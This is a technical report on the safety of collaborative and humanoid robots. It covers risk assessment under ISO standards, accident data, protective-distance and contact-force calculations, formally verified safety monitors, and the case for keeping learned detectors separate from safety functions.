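To help estimate risk, ISO 12100 divides the probability of harm into how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how well people could avoid or limit the harm. In the sorting cell, exposure is almost constant. The likelihood of a wrong movement depends on the classifier, the light and the blocks, and parts catalogues don't list it. Workers' ability to avoid harm depends on whether the movement surprises them. They can easily pull a hand away from a slow arm they are watching, but less easily from one they expect to go elsewhere.

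When a risk is too high, the standard sets an order for reducing it:

1. Change the design so that the machine is inherently safer, for example by slowing the arm, rounding the edges of the boxes, or moving them apart.
2. Add safeguards, such as a scanner that stops the arm, and complementary measures, such as an emergency stop.
3. Give people information, through warnings, instructions and training.

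Measures that work without anyone's attention come before those that rely on it. If all three steps fall short, the assessor can redefine the limits under the flow chart and start over, perhaps by ruling out work below a certain light level. Retraining the classifier doesn't clearly belong to any of the steps. It changes the design, but unlike a rounded edge, it can't be checked by looking at the machine, and it may fix one kind of error while causing another.

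The steps seem stable, but the revision has been slow. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reports that European standards bodies rejected drafts from January and November 2025. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) gave 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the latest draft, and IBF Solutions expected the final edition at the end of the year.

### What accident records can contribute

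An assessor who needs probabilities can turn to accident records, which for robots in general help show when people get hurt. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Thirty-four involved stationary robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the work for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

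In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied severe injuries using the reports that American employers must file when an accident at work puts someone in hospital or causes them to lose an eye or part of the body. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. This matters in any shared workspace because a detector that is good at finding whole people may still miss a hand.

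In the most common type of accident, a machine moves when someone thinks it won't. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven types, and unexpected activation accounted for more than 60 per cent. Sensor and signal errors were more frequent in the later reports. A recent death in South Korea involved unexpected activation. According to a news report (설, 2026, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*), staff at a food factory stopped a robotic pallet loader on 21 September 2026 to deal with a fault and then told everyone to leave the area. A contractor in his forties was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet, when the equipment restarted and crushed him. He died four days later.

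The largest recent study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), identified 1,076 claims and coded 815 of them, or 75.7 per cent, as collaborative. That is not the share of injuries caused by cobots. The coders counted applications such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative, and they had only one to three sentences about each claim. The claims start in 2001, ten years before the robot standard introduced the term "collaborative robot". In 590 cases the coders couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 150 it was. About a fifth of all the claims were for overexertion, which includes strains from lifting parts while loading a robot. The figure is better evidence that people have long worked close to industrial robots than that collaborative applications are dangerous.

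Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate injury rates, so the fall could also reflect changes in how many people worked near robots. *Improvements in robot application safety*, a blog post by Universal Robots, which sells cobots, reports that industrial robots were involved in 169 of 35,732 notable accidents with stationary machinery in Germany in 2018, or less than half a per cent. Most industrial robots work behind fences, so the figure is weak evidence about the safety of working beside a robot without a fence.

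Robot accidents are difficult to count. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne kept only cases in which the narrative confirmed that a robot was involved, which may explain the difference. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* cites the lack of standard injury codes for robots and of detail about how each incident happened. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) notes that the federal reporting system covers only about half of American workers. That system received 9,034 reports in 2024, whereas Sanders and colleagues found fewer than ten robot accidents a year.

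The records contain almost nothing about learning systems. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues had a category for learned software, and a short narrative such as "robot arm struck employee" doesn't show whether a classifier had chosen the wrong box. Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Systems like the sorting cell are also so rare that a lack of recorded injuries would prove very little. An assessor can use the records to decide what to worry about, especially restarts, maintenance and fingers, but needs other evidence to estimate the probability that a learned component will cause harm.

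### Modelling the risks of the sorting cell

Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, propose getting that probability from tests that an explicit model of the risks directs. They adapted RiskML, a modelling language that one of them, Angelo Susi, had earlier used with other researchers to assess the risks of choosing open-source software, and applied it to the sorting cell. The version that they and Adigun and colleagues describe has these main elements:

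- A situation is a set of circumstances in which a risk can arise, such as close interaction between the worker and the arm.
- An indicator is a characteristic of the situation. For close interaction, it is that the human and the robot are in the shared space.
- A domain feature is a measurable property of the surroundings that affects how a learned component behaves. Close interaction has the light level, the speed of the person (from 0 to 2 metres per second) and the speed of the robot (from 0.5 to 2).
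- An event is a change in circumstances that helps or harms a goal. Here it is insufficient distance.
- A condition is the measurable test that triggers the event. The distance between the person and the robot has fallen below x, which is the edge of a safety zone that grows as the arm speeds up.
- A goal is something that a stakeholder wants to achieve or keep. The immediate goal is that contact does not happen. It supports successful collaboration, which in turn supports trust.

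The main addition is domain features, such as light level and walking speed, which an engineer can set in a simulator, measure in the factory, and write into the operating instructions. A tester who instead alters the millions of pixel values in a camera image at random will mostly produce pictures that no camera would take.

The assessor gives each feature in the model a range and, if possible, a probability for each part of that range. A simulator then runs the situation many times with different values and searches for combinations that meet the condition. The results show how likely the event is and which features matter most, and the assessor adds both to the model. In terms of ISO 12100, the situations and events help identify hazards, and the simulated runs help estimate their probability.

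The second situation in the model is online training. Its event is poor AI quality, which threatens the goal of accurate learning and therefore the wider goal that the system respects human needs. An assessor would need a condition that a computer can check, such as the worker having had to correct more than five of the last 50 objects. Suitable domain features might include the colour of the light and how consistently different workers sort borderline shades.

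As Camilli and colleagues describe the model, poor AI quality harms learning and insufficient distance harms the worker, but no path leads from poor AI quality to insufficient distance. Adigun and colleagues, in their account of the cell, warn that poor accuracy from online training may make the arm move unexpectedly and injure someone. An assessor should therefore add an event for unexpected movement, with poor AI quality as a cause and contact as a possible result. Otherwise the model would omit a hazard that exists only because the cell both learns and shares its space with a worker.

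The range for the robot's speed starts at 0.5 metres per second, so the search can't find injuries from a slower arm, such as a finger squeezed gradually against a box. The model also lets the assessor treat the impact of every event as high instead of rating each one. This is cautious, but it rates a bruise the same as a crushed hand, so the two can be ranked only by likelihood. An assessor who follows ISO 12100 would have to add a severity rating for each event.

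### How much of the 2021 agenda remains open

Adigun and colleagues listed five open issues they considered urgent: risk assessment, meaningful test scenarios, acceptable behaviour, human aspects and the understanding of hazards. Researchers have since worked on all five, with uneven results.

Test scenarios have probably advanced the most. The complaint in 2021 was that researchers could easily fool a learned component with artificial inputs, but these were often unrealistic, so it was hard to tell what the failures meant for a real workplace. The York project has since developed digital twins (simulated copies of a robot and its surroundings) and SASSI, a partly automated method that uses simulation to analyse hazards and check safety controllers. Such tools let an assessor describe a test as "a worker reaches across the belt in dim light" rather than as a pattern of pixels. They do not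 establish how closely the simulated worker and light resemble the real ones.

To understand hazards, engineers need explanations of a model's failures that they can act on. Adigun and colleagues offered a partial answer by extracting rules from simulated runs, such as that the system very probably breaks its distance requirement in a very dark room. These rules can only include domain features that someone thought to list, so if nobody lists reflective gloves, no rule will link them to a failure. Researchers at York also applied STPA, a manual method that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control each other.

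Robot standards gave risk assessors no specific guidance on machine learning, and nobody had settled how much testing of a learned component is enough. One proposed measure, neuron coverage, counts how many units of a neural network the tests activate, but it proved a poor guide to real faults. Later methods have improved other parts of the assessment. *Development of an Enhanced Risk Assessment Model for Human–Robot Collaboration* adds psychology, communication and the work environment to the usual physical hazards. It reports a trial at six companies that had had robot accidents in the previous three years, and gives worker-related factors 44.9 per cent of the total weight. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* draws on German collision experiments with sharp tools, in which a robot without collision detection drove the tools deep into soft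 tissue. Both papers help assessors estimate risk, but neither establishes how much testing a classifier needs, so that question is still largely open.

Adigun and colleagues were concerned that operators differ in how they behave and that their reliance on the machine changes over time. Research prototypes have begun to respond to the individual worker's state. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* describes a cobot that adjusts its behaviour to how tired the operator is. According to the paper, current standards treat an operator's abilities as constant, although tiredness affects reaction time and precision. The prototype's protective features run on sensors and controls without a safety rating, so a factory couldn't count them as safety functions.

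Researchers have made the least progress on defining acceptable behaviour. In 2021 there was no systematic way to connect an error by a learned component to a fault in the whole system. York's work on controllers that switch between safe modes of operation helps, because it lets engineers state what is acceptable for the system and not just for the model. But it is still hard to say how often a detector may miss a hand, because the danger depends on whether the misses are consecutive as well as on how many there are. Suppose a detector processes 30 images a second and misses a hand in one of every 1,000, which is about one miss every 33 seconds on average. If the misses are isolated, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels less than two centimetres before the detector finds the hand in the next image. If the same number of misses come in runs of 30, because a sleeve has the same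 colour as the belt, the arm travels half a metre before the detector finds the hand.

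## Setting safe distances and limits on contact

If an arm travels half a metre while its detector misses a hand, whether it injures someone depends on how far away the hand was and how hard the arm can hit or squeeze it. Engineers can calculate limits for both without knowing why a detector might fail. An arm in a locked cage needs no such limits, but one that works beside people needs a minimum distance if it must never touch anyone while moving, or a maximum speed if it may.

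### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, sets out four ways for a robot to work near people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes most of the specification's content.

- In a monitored stop, the robot stands still with its motors powered while a person is in the shared space, and a safety function checks that it doesn't move. It resumes when the person leaves. This suits a fast or heavy robot that someone approaches only now and then, for example to load a part.
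- In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm by a handle near the tool, and the arm moves only while the worker holds down an enabling switch. This suits lifting a heavy part into place, since the robot bears the weight and the person does the aiming.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps moving while people are around, but slows down or stops early enough to avoid touching them. This suits jobs in which people come and go, and robots that drive or walk through a building.
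- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but its force, pressure and speed stay low enough not to injure them. This suits light loads, blunt tools and work in which hands and robot are often in the same place.

An integrator can combine safe distances with limits on contact. A robot might run at full speed in an empty room, slow down as someone approaches, and work at a speed that is safe for contact once the person is next to it.

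For the sorting cell in Bolzano, a monitored stop would halt the arm for most of the shift, because the worker is nearly always there. Speed and separation monitoring would keep the arm away from the boxes whenever the worker reached for them, so power and force limiting is the remaining option. Digit 5 needs speed and separation monitoring because it is supposed to keep its distance from people. Both monitored stops and speed and separation monitoring rely on detecting people, but for a monitored stop, a conventional laser scanner at the edge of the area can often do this without any learned component.

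### The protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person walking straight towards it can reach it. The minimum distance that allows this is the protective separation distance, S:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- v_h, the person's speed towards the robot. Engineers usually take 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, if they don't measure it.
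- T_r, the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within range until the robot starts to brake. It includes delays in the sensor, the software and the communication between them.
- T_s, the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot stands still.
- v_r, the robot's speed towards the person.
- B, the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C, the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or another part of the body can get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
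- Z_d, the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r, the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The formula adds up the distances by which the gap can shrink. The person keeps walking during both the reaction and the braking, which gives v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot continues at full speed until it starts to brake, which gives v_r·T_r, and then travels a further distance B while braking. The last three terms allow for the gap being smaller than measured.

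Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 metres as it does. The last three terms add up to 0.16 metres.

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 1.05 m

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this distance, more than all the other terms combined. Better brakes therefore help mainly by reducing the time the person has to walk closer.

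Now suppose the engineers replace the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network, which takes 0.2 seconds longer to detect someone. The reaction time rises to 0.3 seconds:

S = 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 1.57 m

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the safe distance, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. Filtering out false alarms adds to the delay. If the software processes 30 images a second and waits for three in a row to agree before it reports a person, the two extra images add 17 centimetres.

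Half a metre makes a large difference on a shared bench. If the bench is two metres long and a worker at one end reaches no more than 0.5 metres along it, the arm can work at full speed over the 45 centimetres at the far end with the faster sensor, but nowhere on the bench with the neural detector.

Slowing the arm reduces the required distance only up to a point. At a quarter of the speed, with equally hard braking, the distance falls to 0.47 metres with the scanner and 0.84 with the neural detector. An arm that barely moves still needs 0.32 metres with the scanner and 0.64 with the detector, because the formula assumes that the person keeps walking until the system reacts. A slower detector therefore raises the minimum distance. Where a hand and a gripper have to meet, the integrator will probably need power and force limiting anyway.

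The uncertainty terms depend on the equipment. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) put the error of an industrial arm's position at less than a millimetre, while radar, laser scanners and cameras can misplace a person by up to a few centimetres. So Z_r hardly matters for an arm bolted to a bench. They also point out that many factories use fixed zones, or only check whether anyone is present, instead of recalculating the distance continuously. A fixed zone has to suit the worst case, so it makes the robot slow down more often than the formula requires, but it is easier to verify.

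No term in the formula allows for a person the sensor misses. If the sensor fails to detect someone for one second, that person and the robot can move 2.6 metres closer together, which is more than the distance in either example. Whether the calculated distance is safe therefore depends on how reliably the sensor detects people and whether they move as the formula assumes.

### The contact limit

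If the robot may touch people, the engineer needs to know how much force a collision would produce. ISO's 2016 specification models the robot and the body part it hits as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh, which pushes back harder the more the robot compresses it.

Let m_R be the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. What matters in the collision is their reduced mass, μ:

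μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

If they approach each other at speed v, the energy of their relative motion is ½μv². At the moment of greatest compression, they are moving together and the spring holds all that energy. A spring of stiffness k that exerts a force F stores the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v·√(μk)

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of the load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts, carrying a gripper and block that together weigh 2 kilograms, has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. The body masses, stiffnesses and force limits in the next table also come from the 2016 specification, and the forces and speeds follow from the formula.

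| Body region | Effective mass | Stiffness | Peak force at 1 m/s | Limit for brief contact | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 207 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 480 N | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |

The chest has a lower speed limit than the hand, even though it is three times softer, because it has the weight of the torso behind it and stays where it is when the robot arm hits it. A hand is light enough to be pushed out of the way. For the same reason, making the robot lighter protects the chest much more than the hand. Halving the robot's effective mass to 6 kilograms reduces the force on the chest from 480 to 361 newtons, but the force on the hand only falls from 207 to 202.

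Padding is a better way to protect hands. A pad acts like a second spring in series with the flesh. If the pad is as soft as a chest (25 newtons per millimetre), the combined stiffness at the hand falls from 75 to about 19 newtons per millimetre, and the peak force halves. Some pads can also trigger a stop. Hoffmann (2022), in university lecture slides on humanoid robots, cites AIRSKIN, a safety device at performance level e that connects to any robot controller with safe inputs. Unlike a camera, such a pad responds only after contact, so it has to absorb the first part of the blow.

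### Brief contact and clamping

The speed limits in the table apply only to collisions in which the body part is free to move, termed transient contact in the specification. If the robot traps the body part against something solid, the contact is quasi-static, and the force limit for both the hand and the chest is 140 newtons, half the limit for transient contact. When a collision turns into clamping, the transient limit applies for the first half-second and the quasi-static limit after that.

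Clamping also produces more force. A hand against the edge of a steel box can't move away, so the robot's full 12 kilograms replaces the reduced mass of 0.57 kilograms in the formula. At one metre per second, the formula gives about 950 newtons instead of 207. To stay below 280 newtons, the arm would have to move at no more than about 0.3 metres per second, and then quickly stop pressing on the hand. This estimate is rough because it ignores the push of the motors and any reaction by the robot to the contact.

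At half a metre per second, the arm in the sorting cell would hit a free hand with about 104 newtons, which is well within the limit. If it trapped the hand against a box, the force would be around 470 newtons. Boxes with soft or flexible sides would reduce that force, and a layout in which the gripper never comes down next to an edge would prevent the trapping.

Pressure must be checked as well as force, because a small contact area concentrates the force. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the specification allows 190 newtons per square centimetre in clamping and twice that in a brief collision. If the corner of a gripper spreads 207 newtons over half a square centimetre, the pressure is 414 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the collision limit of 380 even though the force is acceptable. Because a knife's edge has so little area, it rules out power and force limiting at almost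 any useful speed.

The head is an exception to the rule that brief contact may be twice as hard as clamping. The specification gives a clamping limit of 130 newtons for the skull and forehead, but no higher limit for a brief blow. Under the specification, integrators should prevent contact with the skull, face, eyes, ears and larynx wherever that is reasonably practicable. A blow that would only bruise an arm could damage an eye, and a person bending over a bench can bring their head down to the robot's height. The layout therefore has to keep heads out of the robot's path, or a sensor has to stop the robot in time. An integrator who chose power and force limiting to avoid relying on a person detector may still need one.

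### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small, flat metal probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and slowly increased the pressure until each volunteer said it was beginning to hurt. For each place, ISO took the 75th percentile of the results. The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier sources and are meant to prevent minor injuries such as bruises.

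Critics object that the 75th percentile is a strange choice for a protective limit, because it implies that about three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at a lower pressure. They also point out that the volunteers were healthy adults, so the results may not hold for older workers or for people with an injury or a skin condition. The experiment measured slow pressing, and the factor of two for brief contact comes from other literature, not from hitting the same volunteers. Sami Haddadin's research group in Munich has also criticised the estimate of the robot's mass, because it uses half the mass of the moving parts for every pose and direction, although an arm hits harder in some than in others.

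Someone who works beside an arm for eight hours could be knocked many times a day, which is a reason to set the limits at the onset of pain, even though that is far from an injury. Some people also complain that these limits are too strict, and a worker might well accept an occasional knock in exchange for a faster machine. But some margin seems reasonable because the model treats flesh as a perfect spring. Integrators usually make up for this simplification by driving the finished robot into a measuring instrument with a spring and padding that imitate the relevant body part. They have to repeat the measurement if they change the tool or the speed, but not when a classifier receives a new example, provided that a separate safety function enforces the speed limit.

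### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Impact forces are central to a dispute at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed a complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure disregarded several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (2025) reports that Gruendel says he told executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

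Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, traces that claim to tests of the Figure 02 robot in which impact forces were allegedly more than 20 times the threshold of pain. Gruendel also alleges that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had presented before a funding round. Figure denies wrongdoing. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), a spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would contest the allegations in court.

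These claims were untested when the reports appeared. The figure of 20 times is also hard to interpret without knowing which threshold Gruendel means. Twenty times the limit would be 2,600 newtons for clamping the skull and 5,600 newtons for a brief blow to the hand. Either way, a robot that can produce such forces would have to keep its distance from people or use a safety function that caps its speed near them.

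### When stopping makes a robot fall

The distance formula assumes that a robot is safe once it stands still. That is mostly true for an arm on a bench, unless it has trapped someone's hand, but a walking robot can fall if it loses power. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its tip hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. That is roughly 12 times the limit for the chest in the earlier example, although a robot would fold up and fall less neatly than a pole. A falling robot can also hit someone standing beyond the reach of its arms.

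Digit's category 1 stop deals with part of this problem because it cuts the power only after the robot has come to rest. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Digit 5 goes further, dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and needs less effort to stay upright, so kneeling is a better position in which to wait for the person to pass.

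But kneeling takes time. Suppose a robot needs 1.5 seconds to kneel, whereas the arm in the earlier example needed 0.3 to stop. A person walking towards the robot covers another 1.92 metres in the extra time, so the protective distance rises from 1.05 metres to almost three, before counting any extra distance the robot covers. In a warehouse aisle, the robot could have to kneel whenever anyone comes into view. Kneeling also requires more of the robot to work correctly. A braked arm can stay still even if its computer fails, but a humanoid needs its motors, battery, balance sensors and control software to reach the floor safely. If a learned model helps to control the whole body, as it does in Digit, it may also help to control the kneeling that is meant to make the robot safe.

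The existing standards don't cover self-balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes self-balancing machines. The standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) doesn't cover the risks of their moving around, and the one for service robots (ISO 13482) doesn't cover industrial sites. To fill the gap, Agility proposed a new standard, which became ISO 25785-1.

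ISO's scope covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, provided they work where the public has no free access. It excludes robots in homes and those whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover putting it to use in a particular application, the same division as in ISO 10218. Part 2 may matter more to a buyer, because the distance needed around a falling robot depends on the aisles, loads and people at the site.

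The standard has progressed steadily but slowly. The draft was at the working stage in June 2025, according to the entry *ISO/WD 25785-1* in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By mid-2026, ISO had started consulting its members on a committee draft, which still has to pass further votes before publication. Work on a European version began on 2 March 2026, according to DIN. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on 21 September that the standard was still unpublished and had no publication date.

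Agility unveiled a robot for barrier-free work before there was a dedicated standard for judging it. Peggy Johnson, the company's chief executive, says in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid is certified to work outside a protected area, and she blames both the technology and the regulators. Until the standard appears, an assessor can still use ISO 12100 to find the hazards and the distance formula to estimate the space needed, but has to justify the treatment of falls without a standard to rely on.

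### Proving that a controller respects the limits

Even a correct limit can fail to protect people if the software doesn't always enforce it. Testing can find such errors, but a controller may encounter more combinations of positions and speeds than anyone can test. Several groups therefore prove mathematically that their controllers respect the limits. This is especially useful for robots that learn, because the proof can cover a small piece of conventional software that checks or overrides the learned part.

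Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed shields based on reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere a person or robot could get to within a given time. The learned controller proposes a short movement, and the shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of it. The shield then calculates the whole region the robot would sweep through before stopping and the region the person could reach in the same time. If the regions don't overlap, the robot may carry out the movement. If they do, the robot follows the braking manoeuvre that the shield approved in the previous step.

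The robot starts at rest and begins each movement only if it ends in a verified stop, so a safe stop is always available. This guarantee holds whatever the learned controller proposes. The basic version ensures that the robot is standing still before anyone can touch it. Later versions also permit contact while the robot is moving, as long as its energy is low enough, with stricter limits where it could clamp someone.

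The proof depends on the sensors locating everybody within a known error and on nobody moving faster than a stated limit. If the camera misses a person, the shield calculates no region for them and may allow a movement that hits them. The proof also depends on the robot braking and following its path about as accurately as the model predicts. The manufacturer can measure this for an arm. If a humanoid fell while stopping, that would break the assumption that a stationary robot is harmless.

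Mario Gleirscher, Radu Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York start from a list of hazards instead of from geometry. Their case study is a cell in which a robot arm and an operator exchange workpieces and the robot takes them to a spot welder. Engineers describe the hazards, such as the operator entering the cell while the welder is active, and the available responses, such as slowing down, stopping, or switching to a mode that limits force. Software generates a model of how the cell could behave under different controllers. A probabilistic model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of events and their probabilities, selects a controller that keeps risk low without interrupting the work more than necessary. The group generates code for the chosen controller and tests it in a digital twin of the cell.

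The model used in this method can include the probability that a sensor fails and how often operators enter the cell when they shouldn't. But somebody has to supply those numbers, and the result is only as good as they are. The assessor often doesn't know the failure rate of a new learned detector, but can still vary the rate and see whether the choice of controller changes. If the same controller comes out best over a wide range of failure rates, the exact figure matters less.

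*LeanSafeHRC* by Rashid (2026) covers a smaller piece of the problem but proves more about the code. It describes a safety monitor written in Lean, a language in which a computer can run a program and check proofs about it. The proofs apply to the same definitions that run, so there is no separate model that might differ from the program.

The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed and the contact force, as well as whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with four thresholds: a warning distance, a shorter stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. From these it works out one of four risk levels, and each level leads to one action. Rashid ran it on seven states:

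| State | Risk level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present | Safe | Continue |
| Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance | Warning | Slow down |
| Person at a safe distance, robot too fast | Warning | Slow down |
| Person within the stopping distance | Danger | Protective stop |
| Person at a safe distance, force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
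| Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

Lean confirms that the monitor chooses only actions its policy permits at the current risk level, lets the robot continue unhindered only when that level is safe, and never intervenes more strongly than the policy requires. These results hold for every combination of thresholds and readings, not just the seven states.

Because the theorems hold for any thresholds, they hold even for a stopping distance of one centimetre. They prove that the monitor applies the limits consistently but not that the limits are adequate, which Rashid leaves to whoever sets up the application. An engineer would have to calculate the stopping distance with the formula for S and the force threshold from the contact limits. The monitor also relies on correct sensor data, as the first row of the table shows. If a camera misses a worker and reports that nobody is there,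 the monitor lets the robot continue without violating the theorems.

The monitor has not yet run on a robot or with live sensor data. It evaluates each state without considering earlier ones, so it would treat a brief collision and a hand trapped for two seconds the same way if the force were equal. A protective stop could be the wrong response to a trapped hand if the arm then holds its position, and an emergency stop might be wrong for a walking robot. Neither problem is a fault in the proof, but an engineer who reuses the monitor on another machine needs to check that its strongest action is also the safest one.

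### What slowing down costs

The limits protect people partly by slowing the robot. A factory that loses too much output has a reason to loosen the limits or put the fence back. Faroni and colleagues measured the slowdown in a second study, *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025). A Universal Robots arm put small items into four boxes on a table while a person packed, inspected and refilled. The arm stopped when the person was closer than 0.6 metres and reached full speed only when they were more than 1.6 metres away. When it chose boxes at random, it averaged 60 per cent of its normal speed, and each task took 24.7 seconds.

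The researchers reduced this loss without changing the safety rules. They recorded about 90 minutes of work and trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm over the next 14 seconds, given where the arm and the person were and where each was going. Before each move, the arm chose the available box with the smallest predicted slowdown. Its average speed rose to 74 per cent of normal, and the time per task fell by a quarter, to 18.6 seconds. In a harder version, where full boxes stayed on the table until all four were full, the time per task fell by 19 per cent.

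A simpler rule, choosing the box furthest from where the person was standing, took 24.5 seconds and was hardly better than chance. The person moved around too much for their current position to reliably predict where they would be several seconds later. In a simulation, a network trained on safety distances that were 20 per cent too large made worse choices, and tasks took 9 per cent longer than with a correctly trained network.

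It is a sensible use of learning in a shared workspace because the network does not control the safety function. If it predicts badly, the arm heads for an inconvenient box and the safety system slows it down as before, so the factory loses a few seconds. The same network would be far more dangerous if the engineers used it to set how close the arm could come to a person. The method needs the work to be fairly regular, and in the experiment the operator had to press a button at the start of each operation to signal to the network where they were heading.

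## Checking the learned component that detects people

The network that chose boxes in that experiment had no part in the safety function. An assessor has to decide whether to require that separation everywhere or let a learned component, usually one that finds people in camera images, help decide when the robot slows down or stops. Using a learned component this way can make the robot much more useful, but if the component misses a person, that person can be injured, and engineers have no accepted way to prove that such misses are rare enough.

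### The case for a separate safety function

An arm with a safety laser scanner at its base is the clearest example of why to keep AI out of the safety function. The scanner sends out pulses of light, times the reflections, and triggers a stop as soon as anything enters the area around the arm. The integrator sizes that area with the distance formula so that the arm stops before a person can reach it. To show that the moving arm won't hit anyone, the assessor needs to know that the scanner registers anything as thick as a leg, that the scanner and the stop circuit rarely fail, that the arm brakes within a measured distance, and that people don't approach faster than the formula assumes. None of this depends on the AI, so the arm will still stop in time if the learned software mistakes blue for red or plans an absurd path, or if the supplier replaces the model every night.

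*Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 opinion article in EHS Today, applies this reasoning to warehouse robots. It argues that AI may choose the routes, but an independent system with fixed, checkable logic must decide whether a 3,000-pound vehicle stops before it reaches a worker. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, said in 2025 that there was no way to ensure the safety of AI-generated robot movements in line with the standards. Its solution was PARU, a separate monitor that projects a visible line of light around the robot at the distance the formula requires and uses cameras to detect when someone crosses it.

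The scanner must be truly separate from the learned controller. If they share a power supply, for example, one fault can disable both. The controller must also be unable to shrink the protected area or exceed the speed and load for which the integrator measured the braking distance. Conventional limits on speed and weight can enforce this.

### Where a stop is not enough

Stopping a robot keeps it from running into someone, but people can still cut themselves on a stationary blade or burn themselves on a hot casting, and a gripper can drop either one. A long load may also stick out beyond the area the integrator calculated. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. Neither a perfect stop nor a better person detector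 would have protected them from the spreading chemicals. The remedies are conventional, such as covering the blade, letting the casting cool, or restricting what the gripper may pick up.

Needless stops are a more serious objection. A scanner detects that something has entered the area but not what it is. Suppose driverless carts pass an arm 40 times an hour and each one stops it for 15 seconds. The arm then stands still for ten minutes of every hour, which gives staff a reason to bypass the scanner. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade paper, describes technicians who unscrew one half of a fence's electromagnetic lock and fix it permanently to the other half, so that the fence looks locked while the machine runs with people inside. The article promotes a camera sensor as a replacement for fences and gives no figures, so it shows that the temptation exists but not how common the practice is.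 Some factories could also solve the problem more cheaply by rerouting the carts.

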